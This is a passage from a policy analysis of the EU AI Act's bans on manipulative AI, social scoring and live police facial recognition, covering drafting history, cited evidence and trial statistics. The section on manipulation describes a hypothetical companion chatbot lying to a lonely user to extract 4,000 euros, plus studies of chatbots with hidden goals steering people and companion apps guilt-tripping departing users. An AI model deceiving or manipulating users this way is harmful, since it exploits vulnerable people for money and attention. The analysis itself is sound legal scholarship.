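The first two prohibitions became much narrower. A shopping site that tricks customers into an unwanted subscription acts to their detriment, so the leaked wording could have covered it. Under the published wording, the site would have had to use subliminal techniques and cause physical or psychological harm. In the impact assessment, the Commission explained why it had rejected a ban on exploitative profiling and the micro-targeting of voters and consumers. Data protection and consumer law already dealt with much of the problem, it argued, and its proposed Digital Services Act would deal with more. (Legislators later widened the bans on manipulation and social scoring again.)

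The social scoring ban changed in stages. The leaked draft used the phrase "general purpose social scoring". The impact assessment kept the phrase but applied it only to public authorities. In the published article, the Commission kept that limit and dropped "general purpose".

The rules on live identification by police, by contrast, became stricter between the leaked draft and the published proposal. On 15 April, 40 members of Parliament responded to the leak with a letter demanding a ban on biometric identification in public places and the removal of the public security exemption. Six days later the Commission published a partial ban with no general exemption. The letter may not have caused the change, because the leaked text may already have been out of date and six days is a short time to add a prohibition with three exceptions and an authorisation procedure. Earlier campaigns against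 facial recognition could have had more influence. They included Reclaim Your Face, which 12 organisations had started, and a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition to the Commission.

### The evidence for each ban

The Commission was supposed to justify its choices in the impact assessment. In it, officials acknowledged that "robust and representative evidence for harms" from AI was scarce because nobody was systematically collecting it.

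The case for banning manipulation was the weakest. The Commission wrote that evidence suggested companies could design AI products, such as toys and digital assistants, to influence people subliminally. It cited a 2016 request for public comments by the US White House and two magazine articles about digital assistants, from *Wired* and *The Atlantic*. It had somewhat more evidence about vulnerable groups, including a 2018 experiment in *Science Robotics* in which children, unlike adults, gave in to peer pressure from a group of robots. The experiment is good evidence that children are easier to influence than adults, but it doesn't show that any product on the market was harming them, and the Commission named no such product.

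For social scoring, the Commission cited the Chinese government's 2014 plan for a social credit system and two European examples, the Gladsaxe system in Denmark and SyRI in the Netherlands. SyRI searched for possible welfare fraud, and a court in The Hague had ruled that it was opaque and interfered unduly with people's private lives. SyRI was an awkward example for the Commission because the court had stopped it under existing law, which makes it harder to claim that there was a gap in the law. SyRI was also a tool for one area of government, whereas the Commission proposed to ban scoring based on behaviour in many areas of life. The Commission declined to ban AI for allocating welfare benefits, which is closer to what SyRI did.

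The Commission therefore argued mostly from principle. It wrote that mass scoring would unduly restrict people's rights and contradict democracy, freedom and equality before the law. It added that the expert group, Parliament and the campaigners had all asked for a similar ban.

Facial recognition was by far the best documented in actual use. The Commission listed a system in a Madrid train station, a 4 million euro contract for "smart policing" in Greece, and plans in Italy and France. Germany had suspended its plan to install the technology at 134 railway stations and 14 airports. Data protection authorities had blocked its use in schools, and in August 2020 the UK Court of Appeal had found a South Wales Police programme unlawful, partly because it was unclear whom officers could put on a watch list.

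All this showed that the technology was spreading and that some users were breaking the law. The Commission also warned of a "chilling effect", meaning that people might avoid protests or meetings if cameras could identify them, but it cited no measurement of how often this happened. The court ruling can support either a ban or regulation. Clearer rules could solve the problem of unclear rules on watch lists, and the Commission did propose limits on watch lists, places and times for the permitted uses.

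### How the Commission compared and costed its options

The Commission compared five options:

- **Option 1:** a voluntary label for trustworthy AI
- **Option 2:** separate laws for particular problems
- **Option 3:** one law with requirements for high-risk systems
- **Option 3+:** the same law, with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems
- **Option 4:** one law with requirements for all AI systems

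The Commission chose option 3+. Its comparison of the options could not help anyone decide whether to ban a practice, because options 2, 3, 3+ and 4 all contained the same prohibitions. Only the voluntary label lacked them, and it differed from the rest in almost every other way too. To test the bans, the Commission would have had to compare option 3+ with an otherwise identical law that, for example, classed social scoring as high-risk instead of banning it.

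It did list discarded alternatives, probably because the Board had asked for them. One was a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public places. The Commission rejected it because police would lose the technology even in justified cases, such as an imminent terrorist threat. It also rejected relying on the general high-risk requirements alone, because they would not prevent arbitrary use by the authorities. The document thus briefly compared a full ban, a partial ban and regulation for this practice, but not for manipulation or social scoring.

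To draw up the high-risk list, officials started from 132 uses of AI in a draft report by international standards bodies, added others from Parliament and the consultation, and assessed them against ten criteria similar to those now in Article 7. They described no such screening for the bans.

They also calculated what the high-risk requirements would cost. They assumed that an average AI system costs 170,000 euros to develop and that compliance would add 6,000 to 7,000 euros. They put this increase at roughly 4–5%, but their figures give 3.5–4.1%. If every system had to comply, the total in 2025 would be about 3 billion euros, based on the highest estimate of AI investment in the EU. Since they expected only 5–15% of systems to be high-risk, they estimated 100 to 500 million euros, plus about 100 million for outside checks.

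The Commission did not calculate the costs of the prohibitions. The supporting study by Renda and colleagues, from which the Commission took its method, estimated the costs of five high-risk requirements and of the conformity assessment. The Commission came closest to counting an effect of the bans in its section on the environment, where it noted that keeping applications on the "black list" off the market would save energy and reduce carbon emissions. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) does not mention the prohibitions. It states that businesses whose AI is not high-risk "would not have to incur any costs", which, read literally, includes businesses whose products would be banned.

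There is a reasonable defence of leaving the bans out. If a practice has no legitimate value, the profits companies lose when it is banned are not a cost to society. This argument holds for manipulation that injures people, but not for facial recognition, which the Commission itself considered useful enough to permit in some cases. Even a ban on a worthless practice can impose costs on lawful businesses that operate near its limits. For example, an advertiser might need legal advice on what counts as a subliminal technique.

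The officials sent the Board a revised version on 23 February 2021, and this time the Board gave a positive opinion. Its one remaining objection was that the report did not clearly justify its figures for compliance costs. The Board did not repeat its request for a firm justification of the prohibited practices. The summary tables attached to the opinion list the benefit of "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "not quantifiable".

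### Measured harm and stated values

The first list would have looked quite different if measured harm had determined it. Some of the worst cases in the impact assessment involved practices that the Commission decided not to ban. In the UK, a speech recognition system used to detect cheating in English tests for student visas had reportedly led to the wrongful deportation of up to 7,000 people. The British government had also abandoned an algorithm for sorting visa applications after accusations of discrimination. In Amsterdam, a tool that predicted which children would commit crimes had used postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin. The evidence on manipulation and social scoring included nothing on this scale.

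The Commission had considered banning AI in border control, predictive policing and individual risk assessments in criminal law. It concluded that these systems could be beneficial and that requirements on accuracy, transparency, discrimination and human oversight would deal with the problems. This is a fair argument for the language tests, because the harm came from errors, which a more accurate system would reduce. It would not work for social scoring if the objection is to the state rating its citizens at all.

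The Commission did not apply this distinction consistently. In the same document, it described human dignity as inviolable and warned that using data about other people to predict whether someone will reoffend could violate it. Requiring the predictions to be accurate does not resolve that objection, yet the Commission classed them as high-risk rather than banning them. Parliament later secured a partial ban.

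None of the first four bans was based on measured harm. The ban on live facial recognition had the most factual support, because there were known deployments and rulings against them. The social scoring ban was supported by one European court case and a foreign example, and the two bans on manipulation and exploitation by little more than a plausible worry. The Commission defended the list mostly by appealing to values, but those values do not explain what it left out. With the partial exception of facial recognition, the Commission banned practices that European governments had little wish to use and only regulated those that their police forces, border guards and welfare offices already relied on.

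## Manipulation and social scoring

The Commission's 2021 proposal included bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people and social scoring. The Council and Parliament both broadened these bans, and neither tried to remove them. But each ban has conditions that allow a great deal of persuasive software and software that scores people to stay on the market.

### Criticism of the first draft

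In briefings on the proposal, the Commission gave one example for each of its two manipulation bans. One was an inaudible sound played in a truck's cabin, at the frequency AI found most effective, to push the driver to stay on the road longer than was safe. The other was a talking doll that dared a child to do increasingly dangerous things. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) wrote in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that these examples "border on the fantastical", and concluded that the bans might have little practical impact.

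Critics objected mainly to the draft's requirements of intent and harm. The draft covered only systems deployed "in order to" distort behaviour, and few sellers would admit to that. A seller could also offer a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation. The distortion had to cause physical or psychological harm to an individual, so manipulation that only enriched the manipulator remained legal. Harm can also build up slowly, without a single event that a victim could point to.

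They added that the bans largely repeated existing law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already prohibits practices that materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. The draft also covered decisions unrelated to buying, but its harm requirement removed much of that extra coverage. They wrote that a cynic might think the Commission cared more about the bans' "rhetorical value than practical effect".

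### How the wording changed

The table paraphrases the 2021 proposal, the Council of the EU's 2022 position, the European Parliament's 2023 amendments and the final Act.

| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques in (a) | Subliminal | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | As Parliament |
| Intent or effect | Intent | Either | Either | Either |
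| Source of vulnerability in (b) | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation | Age, physical or mental ability, social or economic situation, personality traits | As Council |
| Harm in (a) and (b) | Physical or psychological | Physical or psychological | Significant harm of any kind | As Parliament |
| Who may not use social scoring | Public authorities, or others on their behalf | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |

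The Council answered the objection about intent by adding the words "or the effect". Parliament's main change was to extend the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques. Otherwise, the ban would not have covered a chatbot that openly told lies.

Parliament also narrowed the ban. It required that the technique "appreciably" impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and it replaced physical or psychological harm with "significant harm". The new phrase covers financial losses but excludes small ones. If a shopping site tricks customers into an unwanted subscription, the deception and the financial loss now both count, but a loss of ten euros a month is probably not significant.

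Parliament wanted to protect people from systems that exploit their personality traits, but the final Act left those traits out. According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), the amendments mentioned "personality traits" six times without defining the term. Omitting it made the ban on exploitation clearer, but an app that seeks out impulsive people now falls under that ban only if it also exploits their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

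Other terms stayed undefined. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann expected Article 5 to be hard to apply, partly because it does not specify which manipulation techniques an AI system might use. Liberties, a civil liberties group, asked in *Maximizing Fundamental Rights Protections in the AI Act* (2025) how anyone would measure whether a system had "materially" distorted an opinion.

### A companion chatbot and a lonely user

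Suppose a lonely man of 45 talks every evening to a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner. The chatbot tells him that it will forget him unless he buys an upgrade, which is untrue, and then that it needs another one. In half a year he spends 4,000 euros, most of his savings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break Article 5(1)(a) down into four conditions, all of which the case must meet:

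1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

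There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

The app is on the market, and the lie about forgetting him is deceptive. It matters little whether anyone at the company planned the lie, because the European Commission reads the ban as covering systems that learn to manipulate from their training data or because training rewarded it. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions.

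Distortion is harder to prove. An authority would normally consider how the technique affects an average member of the targeted group, but it may look at a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised. The average-member test comes from consumer law. The man's case is fairly strong because he believed something false about what he was buying. If he had paid for more time with the chatbot only because it was charming, the provider could have argued that this was lawful persuasion.

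Whether the ban applies then depends largely on the size of the loss. The European Commission considers factors such as how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how vulnerable the victims are and how many there are. Losing most of one's savings should be enough. But the effect on each individual must be significant, however many people the system affects. An app that tricked a million users out of 15 euros each might therefore not violate the ban, even though it took 15 million euros in total.

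Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting vulnerabilities, would not help a chatbot user whose only vulnerability is loneliness. The Commission excludes loneliness from it because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness can still violate point (a). If the user were 15 or heavily in debt, point (b) could apply. An authority would then not have to show that the chatbot had impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision, because the ban rests on the assumption that people in these groups are less able to protect themselves.

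The guidelines describe a banned companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. They also describe an allowed one, whose human-like design keeps users engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. A company may not know which kind of app it is selling until it has studied its users for some time.

If the man's case narrowly fails, the AI Act gives him little other protection, because Annex III does not list companion chatbots. Unless the app also reads emotions from his voice or face, the provider's main duty towards him is to ensure he knows he is talking to a machine. He would do better to rely on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which has no threshold of significant harm. The objection that the ban mostly duplicates consumer law is therefore still a good one for commercial manipulation. However, the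 ban adds higher fines and covers manipulation with no commercial purpose, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

### Evidence that AI can manipulate people

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment offered little evidence of AI manipulation, although better research existed by then. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz et al., 2017) reported experiments with advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users. Advertisements that matched a user's personality drew up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than those that did not. Critics pointed out that Facebook's software had partly determined who saw which advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

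In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained an AI system to influence players of simple laboratory games. In one game, players repeatedly chose between two options, and the system got them to choose its assigned target about 70% of the time just by controlling when each option paid out. Little was at stake for the players, but the experiment showed that a machine could learn to steer people without persuading them of anything.

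Experiments published in 2025 came closer to what the ban describes. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss hypothetical financial and emotional decisions with chatbots, some of which had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. In the financial scenarios, 62% of people who talked to a manipulative chatbot moved towards a harmful option, compared with 36% of those who talked to a neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. Giving the manipulative chatbot an explicit list of psychological tactics made it no more effective.

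De Freitas and colleagues, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In roughly two out of five cases, the app replied with guilt, neediness or a similar tactic. In the paper's experiments, such replies increased interaction after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This is good evidence that products on the market use manipulative techniques, but it does not establish significant harm, because staying in a conversation a few minutes longer is unlikely to count as such.

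A much larger study suggests that deception can be hard to separate from persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. A company that only wants to make its chatbot persuasive may therefore make it deceptive as well.

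The worry behind the ban on manipulative AI was reasonable in 2021 and is much better supported now. But researchers have mostly measured changes in beliefs, choices or time spent, while an authority would have to establish significant harm. Lawmakers could have banned the manipulative techniques themselves, along with some harmless products that use them. They required harm instead, which keeps those products legal but is the hardest part for regulators to prove.

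### China's system in the European debate and in practice

Social scoring entered the European debate largely as a Chinese practice. In the popular version, the Chinese state watches everything its citizens do and gives each a single score, on which their loans, travel and jobs depend. One example in the European Commission's guidelines closely resembles this, without naming China. A government rates its citizens on their social contacts, online activity, shopping and how promptly they pay bills, and those with low scores struggle to travel, rent a flat or find work.

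In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, Drinhausen and Brussee (2021), of the think tank MERICS, described the system as a patchwork of databases, blacklists and local trials. They found that it had no nationwide score for individuals, mainly targeted companies and made little use of AI. The best-known local trial, in the city of Rongcheng, gave residents 1,000 points to start with, then added points for good deeds and deducted them for offences.

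The blacklists had more serious effects. People who failed to comply with court judgments, often by not paying debts, could not buy certain tickets. According to official figures, the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets by the end of 2018. But this penalty was for defying a court and did not require a score.

Kostka (2019) surveyed about 2,200 Chinese internet users for *China's social credit systems and public opinion*. Only 7% knew that they were part of a local government's trial social credit system, while most used a commercial one, such as the scoring service of the payment company Alipay. About 80% approved of social credit systems, although people may hesitate to criticise the government in a survey.

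Much of the real Chinese system would not violate the EU ban. Article 5(1)(c) protects people and generally does not cover the scoring of companies. The Act also excludes software that only applies rules written entirely by humans, which probably describes a fixed table of points like Rongcheng's. The ban still has a purpose, because a government could build the system that Europeans imagined. But the Chinese system, the ban's most familiar example, was a poor guide to which practices it would affect, and the more useful examples were in European welfare offices.

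### Two tests for a social score

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw no logic in limiting the scoring ban to the public sector, because private companies control services such as telecommunications and transport, and exclusion from them can be as damaging as losing a public service. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2* also called for the ban to cover private actors. The Council dropped the limit in 2022, as eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* records, and Parliament did the same six months later, so the two institutions agreed on this extension before their negotiations began. Both also deleted the word "trustworthiness", so the ban would no longer be limited to scores that measure whether someone can be trusted.

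The ban now covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The resulting score must lead to bad treatment that meets at least one of two tests:

- **Unrelated context:** the bad treatment happens in a social setting unrelated to the one the data came from.
- **Disproportionate treatment:** the bad treatment is unjustified, or out of proportion to what the person did.

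The European Commission illustrates the unrelated context test with an insurer that raises the price of life insurance because of a customer's spending data from a bank. Its example of disproportionate treatment is a city that withdraws benefits from residents because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day. The Commission contrasts both with a car insurer that charges more because a device in the car has recorded speeding. This is lawful as long as the increase is proportionate, because the data is relevant to the risk of an accident.

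Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observed that "context" can be read broadly. Someone could argue, for example, that credit card records and welfare payments belong to the same context because both involve money. To address this, the Commission considers whether the data has an apparent connection to the purpose of the score and whether people would reasonably expect that use. This test helps in obvious cases but leaves authorities some latitude. For example, the Commission's guidelines allow officials to use records of how people behaved in a refugee camp when deciding on their resettlement or employment, on the ground that the data is relevant.

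Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had also feared that nobody would be responsible, because the seller of a score would blame the customer for how it was used, and the customer would reply that the score had not been decisive. Under the guidelines, the ban can apply even if the score is not the only cause of the bad treatment, as long as it plays a sufficiently important role, and even if one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. If a regulator investigates, the provider and deployer must each show that the practice is legitimate.

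### Why credit scoring and welfare checks are only high-risk

Banks and welfare offices routinely evaluate people, so a ban on all scoring would have made much of their work illegal. In recital 31, the European Parliament and Council wrote that the ban should not affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose. Annex III instead lists credit scoring as high-risk, along with systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits.

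Other EU law makes credit scoring easier to defend. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive limits lenders to relevant information, such as income, expenses and debts, and forbids them to use data from social networks. A lender that obeys the directive will usually stay outside the social scoring ban under both of its tests. A lender that rejects housing loan applicants because of unrelated personal characteristics may be violating the ban.

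No single EU law specifies which data welfare agencies may use. The Commission accepts that they have a legitimate reason to check whether people are entitled to their benefits, but it would prohibit a fraud score that relies on data such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. It also suggests that meeting the high-risk requirements can help keep a system from becoming prohibited social scoring. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that no safeguard can make a prohibited practice lawful, because the safeguards in effect help determine whether the practice is prohibited.

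### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. Many fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), not having Dutch nationality raised the score. An official then checked the highest-scoring applications without being told why the model had selected them. If the official found an error, even a missing signature, the family could lose the entire benefit and have to repay what it had already received.

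The European Commission lists a nearly identical case as an example of prohibited scoring and considers that it meets both tests. A parent's second nationality has no apparent bearing on fraud, and financial ruin is far out of proportion to a missing signature. The authority could not avoid the ban by arguing that an official made the final decision, because the Commission already counts singling people out for extra inspection as unfavourable treatment.

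It is less clear that the ban would have stopped the scandal. The tax authority used the model to choose whom to check, but the ruinous repayments came from its strict reading of Dutch benefits law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. The Commission treats compliance with national law as a sign that bad treatment is justified, provided that the national law respects EU law. Before 2019, the tax authority could have cited that court's rulings in its defence. Parents whom officials selected without AI faced the same repayments, and the AI Act would not have helped them.

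A similar model without the nationality data, and with a fairer repayment policy, would probably be lawful and classed as high-risk. The provider would have to examine its data for bias and make sure officials could understand and override the scores. These requirements directly address the faults in the Dutch model and would still let the authority look for fraud. This is the best argument against banning welfare scoring altogether, but it depends on authorities applying the requirements, and public bodies that already use such systems may have until August 2030 to comply.

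Until then, the ban is the AI Act's main protection for people these systems score. Liberties named a French system as a test of the ban. The national family benefits fund scores recipients to detect incorrect payments, and campaigners who obtained the system's source code concluded that it discriminated. The fund was still using the system in January 2025, a month before the ban took effect.

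## Live facial recognition by police

Parliament and the Council of the EU took opposing positions on live facial recognition by police. A 2021 Council document lists the Commission's other three proposed bans as "absolute" and lists this one separately because it had exceptions.

In a typical deployment, police point cameras at people walking through a busy street or station. Software finds each face in the video, converts it into a series of numbers called a template, and compares it with the templates of people on a watchlist. If the similarity score is above a threshold, an officer gets an alert, compares the video image with the watchlist photo and decides whether to stop the person. With a higher threshold, the police get fewer false alerts but miss more of the people they are looking for.

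### A qualified ban, a full ban and a compromise

Two months after the Commission's proposal, the EU's data protection bodies asked for a much broader ban. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In their joint opinion 5/2021, announced in *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), they called for a ban on all automated recognition of human features in public places, whoever used it and whether it relied on faces, voices or the way people walk.

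The two bodies mainly argued that live facial recognition is disproportionate, according to *Data protection watchdogs call for a ban on automated facial recognition*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. To find a few people, the police must process the biometric data of everyone who passes the camera. The two bodies also doubted that the Commission's exceptions would limit police use much. Some serious offender is nearly always at large, so the police could nearly always justify switching the system on.

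The Reclaim Your Face campaign made a similar case against what it called biometric mass surveillance. Its petition fell far short of the million signatures that would have obliged the Commission to respond, but Parliament soon took up the demand. In a non-binding resolution of 6 October 2021, adopted by 377 votes to 248, Parliament made the rights argument for a permanent ban on automated recognition of people in public places. It applied the risk argument to other police uses of facial recognition to identify people, asking only for a moratorium until the technology met fundamental rights standards and there was evidence that it was necessary and proportionate.

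In December 2022 the Council widened the exceptions. According to EDRi's *Remote biometric identification*, Germany dissented, and Austria reportedly did too. In June 2023 Parliament removed every exception and extended the ban to private companies. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported that by November Parliament was considering limited police use in return for concessions elsewhere. The December agreement restored the exceptions. The table paraphrases the four versions.

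| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is banned from live identification in public | Police | Police | Everyone | Police |
| Exception for victims and missing people | Potential crime victims, including missing children | Potential crime victims | None | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; missing people |
| Exception for threats | Imminent threat to life or safety; terrorist attack | Threat to life, health, safety or critical infrastructure; terrorist attack | None | Imminent threat to life or safety; present or foreseeable terrorist attack |
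| Exception for suspects | 32 types of offence, if the maximum sentence is at least 3 years | The same, plus any other offence with a maximum of at least 5 years | None | 16 types of offence, if the maximum sentence is at least 4 years |
| Searches of recorded footage | High-risk | High-risk | Banned, except for serious crimes already committed, with a judge's approval | High-risk |

The final Act is much closer to the Commission's proposal than to Parliament's ban. Parliament did get a shorter list of offences, in Annex II, and a stricter procedure. But the Act also lets police look for any missing person and for convicted criminals who have not served their sentences, neither of which the Commission had proposed.

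The ban applies only to police and those acting on their behalf. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a supermarket that scans its customers for known shoplifters for its own purposes is using a high-risk system. Data protection law may still prohibit the scanning.

### The authorisation procedure

Article 5 does not itself authorise any police force to use live identification. Before a lawful deployment, several things have to happen:

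1. The member state passes a law permitting it. The state can adopt all the exceptions, some or none, and can set stricter conditions. Without such a law, the ban has no exceptions in that country.
2. The police assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In urgent cases they can register it later, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*.
3. A court or an independent administrative authority approves the specific use, after checking that it is necessary and proportionate. The approval must limit the time, the place and the people concerned.
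4. Two qualified people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. (Article 14 allows national law to waive this check for police if it would be disproportionate.)
5. The police notify the data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI systems of each use.

The Act relaxes the third step in emergencies. If someone has just abducted a child from a railway station, the police can switch on the system immediately and ask for approval within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop and delete everything they have collected.

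The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, except when there is a terrorist threat, the AI Act allows police to use live facial recognition only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. In London, police scan shopping streets for anyone on a watchlist of many thousands of people, some wanted for fairly minor offences. That practice would be hard to defend under the Act.

### Trials in London and Berlin

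London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the last six and published an independent report in 2019. They counted 42 matches that they could analyse. Officers rejected 16 of these after looking at the pictures and lost four people in the crowd. The officers stopped the other 22 people, and the system had identified eight of them correctly and 14 wrongly.

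The police reported an error rate of about 0.1%. Both sets of figures can be correct, because they were calculated differently. The police divided the errors by all the faces scanned, which gives a passer-by's chance of causing a false alert. The researchers divided the successes by the number of matches, which shows how far an officer should trust an alert. Neither figure measures how many wanted people the system missed.

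To measure how accurately live facial recognition identifies people, researchers need to know who is in the crowd. Germany's federal police tested the technology at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018 with about 300 volunteers, who regularly passed through the station and had supplied their photographs. The police reported that the systems recognised the volunteers about 80% of the time, with a false-alert rate of about 0.1%. The interior minister considered the trial a success. But at that rate, scanning all of the roughly 90,000 people who used the station each day would have produced about 90 false alerts daily.

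### Why a low error rate can still mislead

The problem arises because few people in a crowd are on the watchlist. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces, and ten belong to people on the list. If the system detects 90% of those ten, it produces nine true alerts. The number of false alerts depends on how often it wrongly matches the other 99,990 people.

| False-alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
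|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |
| 0.0003% | 9 | About 0.3 | 97% |

At the false-positive rate that police reported in Berlin and London, more than nine in ten alerts would be false. If that rate were a tenth as high, about half of the alerts would be false, so an officer would still need to check each one.

The lowest false alert rate in the table comes from actual police use. The Metropolitan Police's annual report for the year to September 2025 records about 3.1 million faces scanned and 2,077 alerts, of which only ten were false, or roughly three per million faces. It also records 962 arrests. True alerts were far more common than in the example, at about 66 per 100,000 faces, because the police chose their locations and used long watchlists.

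These results are far better than those of the early trials, so the 2019 figures are out of date as evidence of how the technology performs. The newer results still have limits, because the police cannot count the people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed, and a "true" alert means only that the person was on the list, not that they were dangerous.

### Accuracy for different groups

A low average error rate can hide large differences between groups. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, drew attention to this by testing three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst system was wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no system was wrong for more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is a different task from identifying someone, though campaigners often cite the study against police facial recognition.

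In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. When comparing pairs of pictures, many of the algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. But some of the most accurate algorithms showed hardly any difference when they searched a database. A buyer could therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing one of these, which is an argument for requiring tests rather than banning the technology.

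Accuracy also depends on the software's settings. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's software in 2023 and found that it detected 89% of the people on a watchlist at the recommended threshold. With 10,000 people on the list, it wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that threshold, but at lower ones the software produced more false matches for Black people.

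The problem appears to persist in London, where eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but even if 40% of the people scanned had been Black, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve Black people by chance only about once in 80 times. Still, ten false alerts in a year is a small harm compared with many ordinary police errors.

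### The objection that accuracy cannot answer

More accurate software weakens objections based on error rates, but not the objection to mass surveillance. *Policing FRT*, by INCLO, a network of civil liberties organisations, argues that the risks to people's rights would increase even if every system were 100% accurate, because people would lose their anonymity. In the example above, the police scan 99,990 people who are not on the list, and that number is the same in every row of the table. In London, the police scanned about 3,300 faces for each arrest.

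Supporters can reply that most of those people lose very little. The Metropolitan Police almost immediately deletes the templates of people who don't match, and no officer learns who they were. An ordinary patrol also looks at thousands of faces to find a few suspects. This argument is reasonable for a single, well-marked deployment but less convincing for a permanent network of cameras. The police could use such a network to follow a particular person across a city, and they could add names to the watchlist without installing anything new.

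Some evidence suggests that people would change their behaviour. In a 2019 survey of Londoners commissioned by the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, 38% of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition. Yet more than half of all respondents found police use acceptable. Survey answers are weak evidence of how people actually behave, and nobody has shown that police use of live facial recognition has reduced attendance at protests.

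Better accuracy could even strengthen the surveillance objection, because police have more reason to use a system that works. In Britain, where the AI Act does not apply, use has spread beyond the forces that ran the first trials. *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live* (Collings, 2026) describes a letter from eight organisations objecting to one such roll-out. The British government has chosen to regulate. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office announced new legislation and an independent watchdog, and credited the technology with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year.

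### Why searching recorded footage is only high-risk

Police can use the same software to search recordings. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) distinguishes the two uses by timing. Live systems capture, compare and identify in one continuous process, while "post" systems work with material already collected. The AI Act bans live systems, with exceptions, and classes "post" systems as high-risk.

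Article 26(10) adds rules for searches of recordings. The police must link each search to a crime, a genuine threat or a missing person, and may not search indiscriminately. To look for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need approval from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need approval to identify an unknown suspect for the first time if they rely on objective facts connected to the offence. They must also document each search in the police file and report on their searches every year (myctrl.tools, *Article 26(10)*). Member states may pass stricter laws. The Digital Omnibus postponed these requirements to December 2027 because they are part of the rules for high-risk systems. Until then, data protection law mainly governs police searches of recordings.

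Legislators defended the distinction in recital 32 by arguing that live identification has an immediate impact and leaves little opportunity for checks or corrections. This is a good reason, but a limited one. An officer who receives a live alert may have seconds to decide whether to stop someone, whereas a detective with a recording can compare pictures, look for an alibi and ask a colleague.

Police do not always take care even when they have time, however. Austrian police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person. The country's data protection authority found the police's actions unlawful after a complaint by the digital rights group epicenter.works, which describes the case in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*. Software for recordings can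 also be worse than software for live use. The National Physical Laboratory tested the system that British police use to search their national database of custody photographs. Its results, published in December 2025, showed false match rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people at one of the lower thresholds.

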